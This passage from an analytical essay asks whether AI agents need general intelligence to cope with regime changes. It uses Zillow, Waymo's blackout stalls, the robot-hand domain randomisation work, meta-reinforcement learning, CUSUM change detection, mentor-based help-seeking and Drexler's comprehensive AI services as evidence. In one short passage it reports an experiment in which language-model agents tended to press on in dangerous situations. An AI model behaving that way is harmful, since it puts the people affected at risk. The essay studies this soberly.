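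On a house worth $387,000, that would be between $15,000 and $31,000. If the allegation is true and the overlays applied to most purchases, they could account for half to all of the average write-down. The comparison is rough because the houses bought may have differed from those sold. The allegations are also untested. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027, and Real Estate News (2026) reports that Zillow has petitioned the Supreme Court over whether the suit can proceed as a class action.

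Zillow's forecasting errors and its decision to buy houses faster also made each other worse. A forecasting error costs three times as much when a company buys three times as many houses. Zillow said in its announcement that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell its houses on schedule. Repair delays postpone sales, so the company has to predict prices further ahead, which is less reliable.

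Both accounts include a forecasting problem, but neither describes an agent acting alone on a fixed policy. People set the targets, helped to set the prices and, if the investors are right, raised the offers above the model's recommendations shortly before the losses. Zillow is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. It also gives some reason to doubt that general intelligence is a reliable remedy, because the people who allegedly overrode the algorithm had general intelligence.

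### Waymo's cars in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared for this. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

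Waymo (2026) told its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 p.m. It said they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began requesting confirmation faster than remote workers could respond, and some waited at dark intersections for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

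The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. It may have counted each stop as a separate car, since its figure of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentages. It also reports harm that Waymo's filing leaves out. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that someone waited on hold for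 53 minutes.

A modest increase in requests can suddenly overwhelm a remote team. Suppose the team can answer 40 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits long when 35 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. The next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, probably blocking others. The actual numbers are unknown, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

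Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The two are hard to separate because asking for help was part of the cars' policy. Asking when in doubt is reasonable for a single car, but hundreds of cars with the same policy met the same condition that evening, and their requests slowed the answers that the policy needed quickly. Stanford CIS makes the related point that remote workers may struggle to free robotaxis that have blocked one another if they deal with each car separately.

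Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also now tell cars that their region is blacked out, information they lacked before, so that they send fewer requests. Neither change requires a car with general intelligence, although people devised both only after the event.

Strictly speaking, the power cut was a rare event rather than a regime change, since the old conditions returned within days. It is better evidence about human backup than about fixed policies. Human drivers also had trouble, enough that police directed traffic at some intersections and the city advised residents to stay at home. There is no fair comparison with them, however, because nobody has published how long the average human driver blocked the road.

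### Why some systems coped

The fixed forecasts for Mid-C and Palo Verde probably held up because the crisis hardly affected those markets. Among systems that did face a large change, those whose predictions could soon be checked recovered better. Instacart finds out whether an item is on the shelf as soon as a shopper looks for it, and each day's electricity auction produces 24 hourly prices to compare with the forecast. Zillow, by contrast, sold fewer than a third as many houses as it bought in its last full quarter before the announcement. It did not yet know what most of its recent purchases would sell for, so even an excellent learning system would have had little data to learn from.

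It also mattered whether people could undo what the system had done. The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis alerts at once, and an Instacart customer could accept a different brand of toilet paper. Zillow could stop making offers, but it still owned thousands of houses.

A more general agent might have made up for slow feedback with other information, such as asking prices or housing market news. Zillow's managers had access to both, since property listings were the company's main business, but the company still paid more for homes than it could expect to get back.

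## Whether wider training can cover the unforeseen

Wider training is the obvious remedy when an agent fails because its training was too narrow, but according to Premise 3 it doesn't remove the problem. Although developers can't collect records of events that haven't happened, they can vary a simulator until the agent has practised in conditions stranger than any it is likely to meet.

### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

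Domain randomisation means training an agent in many versions of a simulator that differ at random in their physics or appearance. No simulator matches reality exactly, so an agent trained in only one version may fail on a real robot. If the versions differ enough, reality may fall within their range.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, applied this at OpenAI to a five-fingered hand that learned entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which turns would solve the cube, so the agent only had to carry them out without dropping it. The researchers also automated the choice of how much to vary:

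1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program picks one property, such as the size of the cube, and sets it to the edge of its current range. Every other property takes a random value within its own range.
3. The program records how well the agent does over a number of such attempts.
4. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range at that edge. If it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows it.
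5. The program repeats this with other properties, and the agent meanwhile trains on environments drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The program also varied friction, motor delays, sensor noise and lighting.

Varying gravity in training is useful, even though nobody expects it to change, because no single set of movements then works everywhere and the agent gets no direct information about which version it is in. Its network retains information from one moment to the next, so the agent can score well across the whole range by registering how the cube responds and adjusting. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it learns to do this once the range is too wide for the network to memorise a separate solution for each environment.

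They tested for such adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials, in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The average flip took about 5.6 seconds at first and about 4 seconds later. When the researchers erased the agent's memory partway through, flips slowed and then sped up again. An abrupt change in the simulated physics had the same effect, with more failures. When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, though the hand never performed as well as an intact one. The network's parameters stayed frozen throughout. In the terms used here, the hand is a narrow learner, because its behaviour changes with what it has just experienced.

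The benefit also carried over to the real robot. The researchers compared two agents with the same training time on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of orientations. The agent with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The agent with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Longer training with even wider ranges raised the real-hand average to 32.0, although each of these real-hand averages comes from only ten trials.

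The cube was much harder. With sensors inside the cube, the best agent succeeded in two of ten attempts at a sequence as difficult as solving a fully scrambled one. It never succeeded with cameras alone. Its training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, accumulated over several months.

Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The agent had not trained for any of these disturbances but could still make several moves under each one. They did not measure how much worse it performed.

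### Ten thousand levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested how much variety an agent needs. They built Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels, then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

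In another test, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the order became random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A developer looking only at the training scores would have seen steady progress.

A program can easily generate ten thousand levels, but the new levels came from the same program as the old ones, so the result covers only new layouts of a familiar game. More examples help only if they vary the thing that later changes. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, another 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have taught the agent described earlier to pursue the coin.

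### How practice on many tasks becomes inference

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on a range of tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. In the version relevant here, the agent has a memory, and each training episode draws a new task without identifying it. The robot hand learned to learn this way as a side effect of its varied training.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why such an agent comes to approximate Bayesian inference. For example, a network might be trained to predict the rolls of a three-sided die with unknown odds. Each training episode uses a new die, and all combinations of odds are equally likely. If seven of the first ten rolls in an episode show side A, the next roll will show side A in 8/13, or about 62%, of all training episodes that begin this way. A network that learns to predict the next roll as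 well as possible will therefore assign side A a probability of about 62%, which is what Bayes' rule gives. Nobody has to program the rule, because the frequencies in the training data already match its answers.

In general, if θ stands for a possible task and x₁ … xₜ for what the agent has observed so far, the ideal prediction is

P(next | x₁ … xₜ) = Σ P(θ | x₁ … xₜ) × P(next | θ, x₁ … xₜ)

Each possible task implies its own prediction, and the agent weights that prediction by how probable the task now is. The starting weights, P(θ), are the tasks' frequencies in training.

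Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on 14 small tasks whose ideal behaviour they could calculate. Ten were prediction tasks like the die, and in the other four the agent chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents and stored much the same information, though often less compactly. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not find it.

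### Adaptive Agent and its successors

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a DeepMind team tried the same approach with far more varied tasks. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world whose rules change from task to task. For example, two objects may vanish when they come close together, and a new one may replace them. The agent may have to discover such a rule by experiment, and combining the wrong pair can make the goal unreachable. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory.

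AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, from which a program kept selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. The team then tested it on 1,000 tasks outside the training set, without changing its parameters. On more than 80% of them, its final score was higher when it was given more trials. It kept improving with up to 13 trials, although it never had more than six in training.

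The team also wrote 30 new tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and human players. Both improved over successive trials, at similar rates. The comparison of scores is less reliable, because the players reported a lag in the controls. AdA failed a few tasks that people solved. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation the team calls "extremely rare" in the simulated world.

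The simulated world allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the training pool contained about one in 4 × 10²⁹ of them. This is good evidence that an agent can handle situations its developers have not listed. But the test tasks used the same kinds of objects, goals and rules as the training tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the field up to AdA, describes how researchers usually hold some tasks back from the training pool for testing. Like the spam filter's score on unseen emails, a good score on such tasks supports predictions about further tasks from the same source.

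Newer experiments have tested agents on types of task that were not in their training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained language-model agents on four types of simulated household task, including heating an object, and tested them on two others. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 58.1% of the time at cooling an object and 36.0% of the time on a task called Pick2. The agent trained with meta-reinforcement learning succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, but it still did worse on these tasks than on new examples of the four familiar types, where it scored between 89.5% and 100%.

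A simulated robot arm in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did worse. It handled variations within a single skill almost perfectly and did well on 45 training tasks, but failed to generalise to five new ones. Forty-five tasks are very few next to 25 billion, so this doesn't show that wider training would have failed. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PEARL, an older method, adapts poorly to tasks unlike most of those it trained on, although the comparison was meant to test a rival method.

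### When the true task had no probability

The Bayesian account gives a precise meaning to "covered by training". Let θ* be the task the agent actually faces. For any sequence of observations, an ideal Bayesian agent satisfies

P(x₁ … xₜ) ≥ P(θ*) × P(x₁ … xₜ | θ*)

The left side is the probability the agent gives to everything it observes, and the last factor is the probability someone who knew the true task would give it. If the true task made up one in 1,000 training episodes, the agent's probability for the whole record is at worst 1,000 times lower than that person's. Over 100 observations, that is an average shortfall of about 7% per observation. An ideal agent therefore recovers quickly even if the true task was rare in training.

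If P(θ*) is zero, the right side is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is among those in training, and they list generalisation beyond the training distribution as an open challenge. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives error bounds for test tasks that come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Like Ben-David's, these bounds can't be used to certify an agent before an unforeseen change.

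In practice, a task that is very rare in training can be as bad as a missing one. If a task has a probability of one in a million and the developers run 100,000 episodes, it has a 90% chance of never coming up. AdA's failure with the tool suggests that a real network can also fall well short of the ideal on tasks that come up occasionally.

Suppose the stock-ordering agent's developers train it on simulated shops with average delivery times from 10 to 40 days, always with a standard deviation of 2 days. If the agent used a single reorder point for every shop, it would need about 3,900 units to avoid running out in 95% of deliveries overall. In a shop where deliveries average 20 days, that would leave an average of about 1,900 units on the shelves when a ship arrived, compared with 330 under the original rule. In a shop where they average 40 days, the agent would still run out before 72% of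 deliveries arrived. An agent with a memory can do better by estimating its own shop's delivery time and setting the reorder point to match.

The war then raises the average from 20 days to 35, which is inside the training range. But if the average never changed during a training episode, the ideal agent for those episodes gives old and new deliveries equal weight. After 20 deliveries in peacetime and five in wartime, it estimates an average of 23 days and reorders with about 26 days of stock, which is far too little. So the developers also have to include shops whose delivery times change partway through an episode. Akkaya and colleagues found something similar with the robot hand, which did worse when a joint broke during a trial than when it had been broken from the start. They suggest that the agent may have "locked-in" what it had learned earlier.

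Even after the agent has learned the new average delivery time, it can still run out of stock too often, because the war also raised the standard deviation to 5 days, whereas every simulated shop had 2. If the agent reorders with 35 + 1.645 × 2 = 38.3 days of stock, the stock lasts until the delivery arrives about 75% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The original fixed rule managed about 1%, so incomplete coverage is still a large improvement.

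Wider training still gives some protection just outside its range. If deliveries came to take 60 days, an ideal agent would assume 40, the closest value in that range. The shelves would be empty for about 17 days per delivery, compared with 37 under the old rule.

A legal ban on the supplier is different, because it doesn't correspond to any delivery time. When a ship fails to arrive, the agent can only treat the supplier as slow, so it raises its reorder point and keeps placing orders that are now illegal. To cover the ban, the developers would need a simulator in which buying from a supplier can become illegal, an input representing the law, a penalty for breaking it and the option of buying elsewhere. These are easy to add once somebody has thought of them, but the next law might instead limit how much stock a shop can hold or require a licence for each shipment.

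Premise 3 is therefore true as worded, since wider training leaves some changes uncovered. But the argument needs the stronger claim that an uncovered change is likely enough and harmful enough to rule out relying on the agent. Wider training makes uncovered delays and price rises less likely, but does little about changes to what the agent can do or is allowed to do.

### Building skills in one at a time

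People who work on or write about large AI models disagree on the same question. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that AI companies buy many training environments, each of which teaches a model a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. If they can't, he thinks general intelligence isn't close, because people can start work without first rehearsing every program they might ever use.

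Patel's best example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel accepts that, but points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that her job includes many other small tasks like this one. Building a separate training process for each would cost more than it was worth. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such processes for them.

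Patel's argument concerns ordinary differences between workplaces, but it applies even more strongly to a regime change. If developers can't afford to prepare a model for every laboratory's slides, they can hardly prepare it for every law a parliament might pass.

Patel's inference from the companies' behaviour is weaker. A company may train a model in a skill because customers want it this year, even if it expects models to learn such skills themselves later. It may also be cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it again. Patel accepts this second explanation for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

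A comment beneath his essay argues that training in enough varied environments might do for action what training on text did for common sense, producing agents that can enter a new situation, work out what to do and take notes as they go. AdA is a small-scale example, since practice on billions of tasks made it quick at new ones. A program generated AdA's tasks, but people have to build many of the environments for office work. If a model needs thousands of these environments before it generalises, as the Procgen agents needed thousands of levels, building them could be very expensive.

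The comment also suggests that thousands of copies of a model could share their experience and together learn a job faster than a person would. It makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Many regime changes, such as a new tariff or the closure of a sea route, also happen only once, and the losses occur before there are many examples to learn from.

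Others expect scale to be enough. Transformer's article on the dispute, *Teaching AI to learn*, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that scaling up AI systems further will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. One argument for this view is that almost every situation resembles something in a large enough body of text. The stock agent has never encountered an embargo, but many books describe embargoes, blockades, epidemics and rationing.

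This reply is strong against the claim that a new event must be new in every respect, but a resemblance to past events may not settle what to do. Histories of earlier embargoes describe how merchants found other suppliers, but not which supplier can deliver to this shop next week. A resemblance can also mislead, as when COVID-19 patients set off alerts that hospitals had designed around bacterial sepsis.

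*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay close to Patel's position, adds that records barely exist for many skills, such as psychotherapy, private negotiation and the use of obscure factory equipment. It also argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when conditions change. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years, compared with 23 years for a professional player by the essay's deliberately generous estimate. Some leading players suspected that opponents who met AlphaStar repeatedly were learning how to beat it, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

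### What a simulator can invent

In 2026, Waymo used a generative world model to simulate rare events, probably the most ambitious attempt to widen training coverage. A world model is an internal representation of how the environment responds to actions and events, and a generative one can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about every two years, while a simulator can produce thousands of versions of it in a day.

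Such a model can combine familiar things, such as a flood, a dark street and a fallen tree, in unfamiliar ways. It can also simulate quantities beyond their recorded range. But the agent learns the right response only if the simulated consequences are roughly right, and a model that has learned from recordings is least reliable in situations that were never recorded. FourCastNet, the weather network, is a learned simulator. An emergency planner who practised on forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones would have prepared for storms weaker than the real ones.

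The simulator doesn't have to be exact, however. Akkaya and colleagues didn't try to match the physics of their simulated cube precisely to the real one, and relied on varying the simulation to cover the difference. This works if the real conditions fall within the simulated range, which is easier to arrange for friction than for people's reactions to a new law. Lucas's firms changed their behaviour because the policy had changed, and a simulator built from their earlier behaviour would not have included that change.

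Developers also decide how much of the world a simulator includes. One that covered only the surroundings of a single Waymo car could have generated thousands of intersections with failed traffic lights without revealing the main problem in the San Francisco power cut, which was that the remote team was overloaded.

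## Whether retraining and human backup are enough

Some changes will fall outside an agent's training, however broad it is, and people will then have to retrain the agent or make the difficult decisions themselves. According to premise 4, this help comes too late or costs too much.

### The retraining cycle

Retraining an agent after a regime change takes five steps:

1. Someone, or a monitoring program, notices that results no longer fit the old pattern.
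2. Engineers work out what has changed and which part of the policy it affects.
3. They collect data from the new conditions.
4. They train the agent again on those data.
5. They test the new version and put it to work.

The delay matters more when conditions change more often. If they change every five years and the cycle takes three months, the agent works with an outdated policy about 5% of the time. If they change every six months, the same cycle leaves it outdated half the time. Premise 4 can therefore be true of one job and false of another, even if the engineers are equally quick in both. Instacart's engineers restored most of their model's accuracy in about three months, which was tolerable because the pandemic lasted much longer.

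In the stock-ordering example, retraining takes almost no time because the formula needs only a new average and a new standard deviation, but collecting the data is slow. With a standard deviation of 5 days, the shop needs (1.96 × 5 / 2)² ≈ 24 deliveries to estimate the new average to within two days with 95% confidence. If each delivery takes 35 days and the shop orders one at a time, that takes more than two years.

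But the shop doesn't have to wait that long for an improvement. A single delivery under the new conditions has a 95% chance of being within 10 days of the new average, whereas the old average is off by 15 days. The owner can make a rough correction after one delivery and refine it later. Calling the shipping company might be even quicker.

### How soon a detector can notice

Change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to tell a real change from ordinary fluctuation as early as possible. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the work of Gary Lorden, the Caltech mathematician who developed the field's theory of worst-case detection delays.

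The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised for quality control in the 1950s. It gives each observation x a score, the logarithm of how much likelier x is under the new conditions than under the old. The detector keeps a running total W, which it never lets fall below zero, and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

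Here f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change.

Suppose the average delivery time rises without warning from 20 to 21 days, while the standard deviation stays at 2 days. The score of a delivery that takes x days is then (x − 20.5) / 4. A 23-day delivery adds 0.625 to the total, and a 19-day delivery subtracts 0.375. Before the change the scores average −0.125, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. Afterwards they average +0.125, and the total climbs.

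A lower threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give Lorden's approximation for this trade-off:

average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. D is the information that each observation carries about the change, which equals the average score after it. For the shop, D is 1² / (2 × 2²) = 0.125. With one false alarm per 1,000 shipments, the delay is about 6.9 / 0.125 = 55 shipments. If the shop receives one every three weeks, that is more than three years.

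*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies D units on average, and the detector must accumulate ln(γ) units before it can stop. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 18 shipments for the shop. More informative observations affect the delay much more. The paper applies the formula to a language model that begins to make things up, and estimates that each token (a word or part of one) carries about 3.5 units of evidence. That is 28 times as much as a delivery time carries here.

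The approximation is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At one per 1,000 shipments, it overestimates the delay because it corresponds roughly to an alarm threshold of ln(1,000) = 6.9, which is higher than the shop needs. A threshold of about 4.3 gives that false-alarm rate and cuts the delay to about 31 shipments, or nearly two years. A chain of 30 shops that pooled its records could gather 31 deliveries in about three weeks, provided the goods came on separate ships. At the same threshold, the chain would have a false alarm about every two years.

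Even the single shop would lose little by waiting, because the one-day rise causes only two or three extra stockouts over 31 shipments. After a two-day rise, the shop would run out before 26% of deliveries instead of the intended 5%, but the detector would need only about 10 shipments to raise the alarm, so the shop would again have about two extra stockouts. A change that takes long to detect often does little harm in the meantime, though this depends on how quickly the losses grow with the size of the change.

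Lorden's result also limits how much general intelligence can help. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same false-alarm rate, if the observations are independent and the two distributions are known. A general intelligence that saw only delivery times could not beat CUSUM. To notice the change sooner, it would need other evidence, such as news of the closure, and a narrow detector could use a shipping bulletin too.

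Designers rarely know what the new distribution will be. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe detectors that estimate it from recent observations. When false alarms are very rare, these detectors are nearly as fast as one given the new distribution in advance. But designers still have to decide what to measure and which family of changes to look for. For example, a detector that tracks delivery times will not react if the goods start to arrive damaged.

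A jump in the average from 20 days to 35 is easy to detect, and the alarm goes off while the first late ship is still at sea. But the detector doesn't identify the cause of the delay, which the owner needs to know to choose a response. The right response is to reorder if the ship has sunk, to wait if the dockers are on strike, to hold more stock from now on if the route has closed, and to find another supplier if the current one has gone bankrupt.

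### Abstaining and asking for help

Until engineers retrain it, an agent can abstain instead of applying its old policy, either by doing nothing or by taking a safe default action, or it can ask a person to decide. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake that the person would prevent, multiplied by the mistake's cost, exceeds the cost of asking. If a bad order costs $2,000 and a manager's attention costs $20, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 1%.

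Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, argues for this approach because training data leave some choices open. In his example, a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A system with broad knowledge of people would guess that the owner wants to keep the vase, so general intelligence helps here, but asking the owner is safer.

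Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees learn by trying every kind of action, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be fatal. Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved that an agent can avoid this by asking a mentor for help. Over time, their algorithm's performance approaches the mentor's, while the proportion of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The total number of questions can still grow. For example, an agent that asks 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million has cut its rate from 1% to 0.1%.

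The proof is about the long run, so it does not rule out a burst of questions in the week after a sea route closes. It also measures the agent against the mentor, and matching the mentor may not be good enough if nobody yet knows how to run the shop under an embargo.

Plaut and Sarah Liaw have a similar result for agents that learn when to abstain without a mentor. It needs stronger assumptions, including that the agent has a fallback action that never causes a catastrophe. A chatbot usually has one, since it can decline to answer. But if a stock-ordering agent places no orders, the shelves will run empty, and a driverless car that stops where it is can block an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

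The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and his colleagues tested this in mazes and in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Their agent could hand control to a mentor that had trained on the altered levels. They found that sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, were ineffective. A simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better.

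This is probably because a screen with the coin in a new place still looks like an ordinary CoinRun screen. The simple rule ignores how the screen looks and responds to the lack of success. It suits tasks in which failure shows up as delay and does no damage while the agent waits. It would not have helped with FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts, which arrived on time and looked normal.

Language models also give imperfect signs of when they should ask for help. Plaut and his colleagues found that after the initial training on text, the probability a model assigns to its answer on a multiple-choice question closely matches its accuracy, but that it no longer does after the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. The probabilities still help to separate right answers from wrong ones, so developers could have a model ask for help when its probability falls below a cut-off. They would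 have to find the right cut-off by testing, and a regime change could make it wrong.

In another experiment, agents built on language models tended to continue in dangerous situations. The researchers then added an instruction that the agent could quit, and should do so if it could not rule out harm. This raised the agents' average safety by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. After a regime change, the same instruction could reduce helpfulness more, because an agent might have reason to quit nearly every task.

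### When people cannot help in time

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds, and five seconds is too little time for a remote worker to look at the scene, understand it and take control. The shop's manager, by contrast, has weeks to step in. Whether a person can help in time depends on how long the agent can safely wait, so developers can sometimes make human backup work by giving the agent a way to wait safely for longer.

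Another problem is that many agents may need help at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each need help 1% of the time, independently of one another. A team of five could handle all simultaneous requests more than 99.9% of the time. But if a single event confuses every agent, all 100 need help at once, as happened on a larger scale with Waymo's cars. Keeping 100 people on call for such a day would cancel most of the savings from automation, which is the strongest argument that human backup costs too much.

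The common cause can also make the problem easier to solve. If every agent is asking about the same closed route, one person can answer them all with one message. This works only if someone recognises that the requests share a cause and has a way to send the answer to every agent.

People also lose skills they seldom use. Suppose a manager used to place 250 orders a year, and the agent now refers one order in 1,000. The manager then decides one order every four years, probably an unusually hard one. Plaut's proof treats the mentor's ability as given, but a mentor gets less practice as the agent asks for help less often. Companies can run drills, but only for emergencies the trainers think of.

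So premise 4 is false as a general rule. It holds where a change does serious or irreversible harm before anyone can respond, where new changes arrive faster than engineers can complete the cycle, or where employing enough people to cover the worst day would cost more than the agent saves. Much open-ended work, including running most shops, meets none of these conditions most of the time.

### Drexler's services

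Premise 4 also assumes that the outside help is human, and so limited by the speed and price of human work. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed automating this help. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part, and one of them develops new services.

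Drexler started from how developers already make AI systems. They choose a task, then design, train, test and deploy a system, and later upgrade it in response to feedback. AI was already doing parts of this work. If AI did all of it, the systems together could produce whatever new service people asked for, and could improve AI technology itself without any system rewriting its own program. He described general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, which the development process as a whole can have even if no single product does.

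In the stock example, one service would detect late deliveries, and another would scan the shipping news and identify the closed route. The development service would then train an ordering policy for 35-day deliveries and test it before the shop installed it. If a law banned the supplier, the development service could build a program to check orders against the law, which the old agent could not do. Each ordering agent would be narrow and have a fixed policy, but the system as a whole would adapt.

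Drexler gives several reasons to keep AI development separate from use. A translation program doesn't need to include the machinery for developing AI. A central developer can use far more computing power and time for learning than a single product could, and can learn from every copy at once, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Developers can also test a stable product thoroughly before they release it, which is much harder if the product keeps changing itself.

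A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translation system would benefit from knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, although it only translates text. Similarly, a service that only orders stock could draw on extensive knowledge of wars and embargoes. An agent may therefore need broad knowledge to cope with a change, but not the ability to do a wide range of tasks well.

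People would still decide what they wanted from the services. Drexler accepts that faster reactions in markets and on battlefields give people a reason to hand tactical decisions to AI despite the risks. He thinks the incentive is weaker for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before they act on it. A shop owner, for example, might let a program place daily orders but still decide whether to leave a market.

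### Is the whole system a general intelligence?

One could reply that a system able to develop any service is itself generally intelligent. Drexler would agree, since his subtitle is "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence". But he disagrees that general intelligence requires a single agent with its own goals.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report questions whether narrow parts are enough. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on. People handle them with common sense, which presumably comes from understanding thousands of other subjects. According to the review, Drexler accepts that such tasks need an AI that has broad knowledge, can reason across subjects and can learn on the fly, and that building one may require new designs. He replies that this AI would still be a service and need not be an agent.

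Much of premise 5 still holds under this reply, because at least one part of the system must be general in the sense of adaptation. But the reply undermines the conclusion that the agent in charge must be generally intelligent. The general part could work like a consultant who answers a question about the embargo and has no further role in running the shop. Defenders of the argument can keep the conclusion by counting the shop's agent and all its services as one agent, but the conclusion then no longer implies that any single program must be able to do everything.

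The development service could also face a regime change in its own work. If it has only built forecasting systems, it may not know how to build a system that negotiates import licences. But its work is likely to change less than the work of its products, because fitting a policy to new data is much the same in war and peace. It would still have to wait for data from the new conditions, as a human developer would.

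A single agent may also react faster, because it doesn't have to wait for others. Suppose an attacker on a computer network changes methods every ten minutes. If the services take one minute to detect a change, five to diagnose it, and 30 to build and test a defence, and a person takes an hour to approve it, the defence is ready after 96 minutes. By then the attacker has changed methods nine more times. An agent that adapted as it worked could skip the handovers, but it would also skip the testing and approval, which are the main safety advantages of Drexler's design.

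Slate Star Codex expects such differences in effectiveness to create pressure to build general agents eventually, but reports that Drexler disagrees. Ngo also doubts that specialised systems will get there before general ones. The size of the advantage depends on the work, since a few hours' delay would be fatal on the network but hardly noticeable in the shop.

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he has since acknowledged that one general language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now thinks general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed, which weakens his argument that they would be more complex than a collection of services. He still believes that his model describes how people use AI, since companies adapt general models to particular roles through further training and instructions. But although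 these products are used in narrow roles, they are capable of a wide range of other tasks.

### Keeping generality with people

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) accepts much of the case for general intelligence but argues against building it. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks this combination makes humans so effective and would allow AI to replace them entirely.

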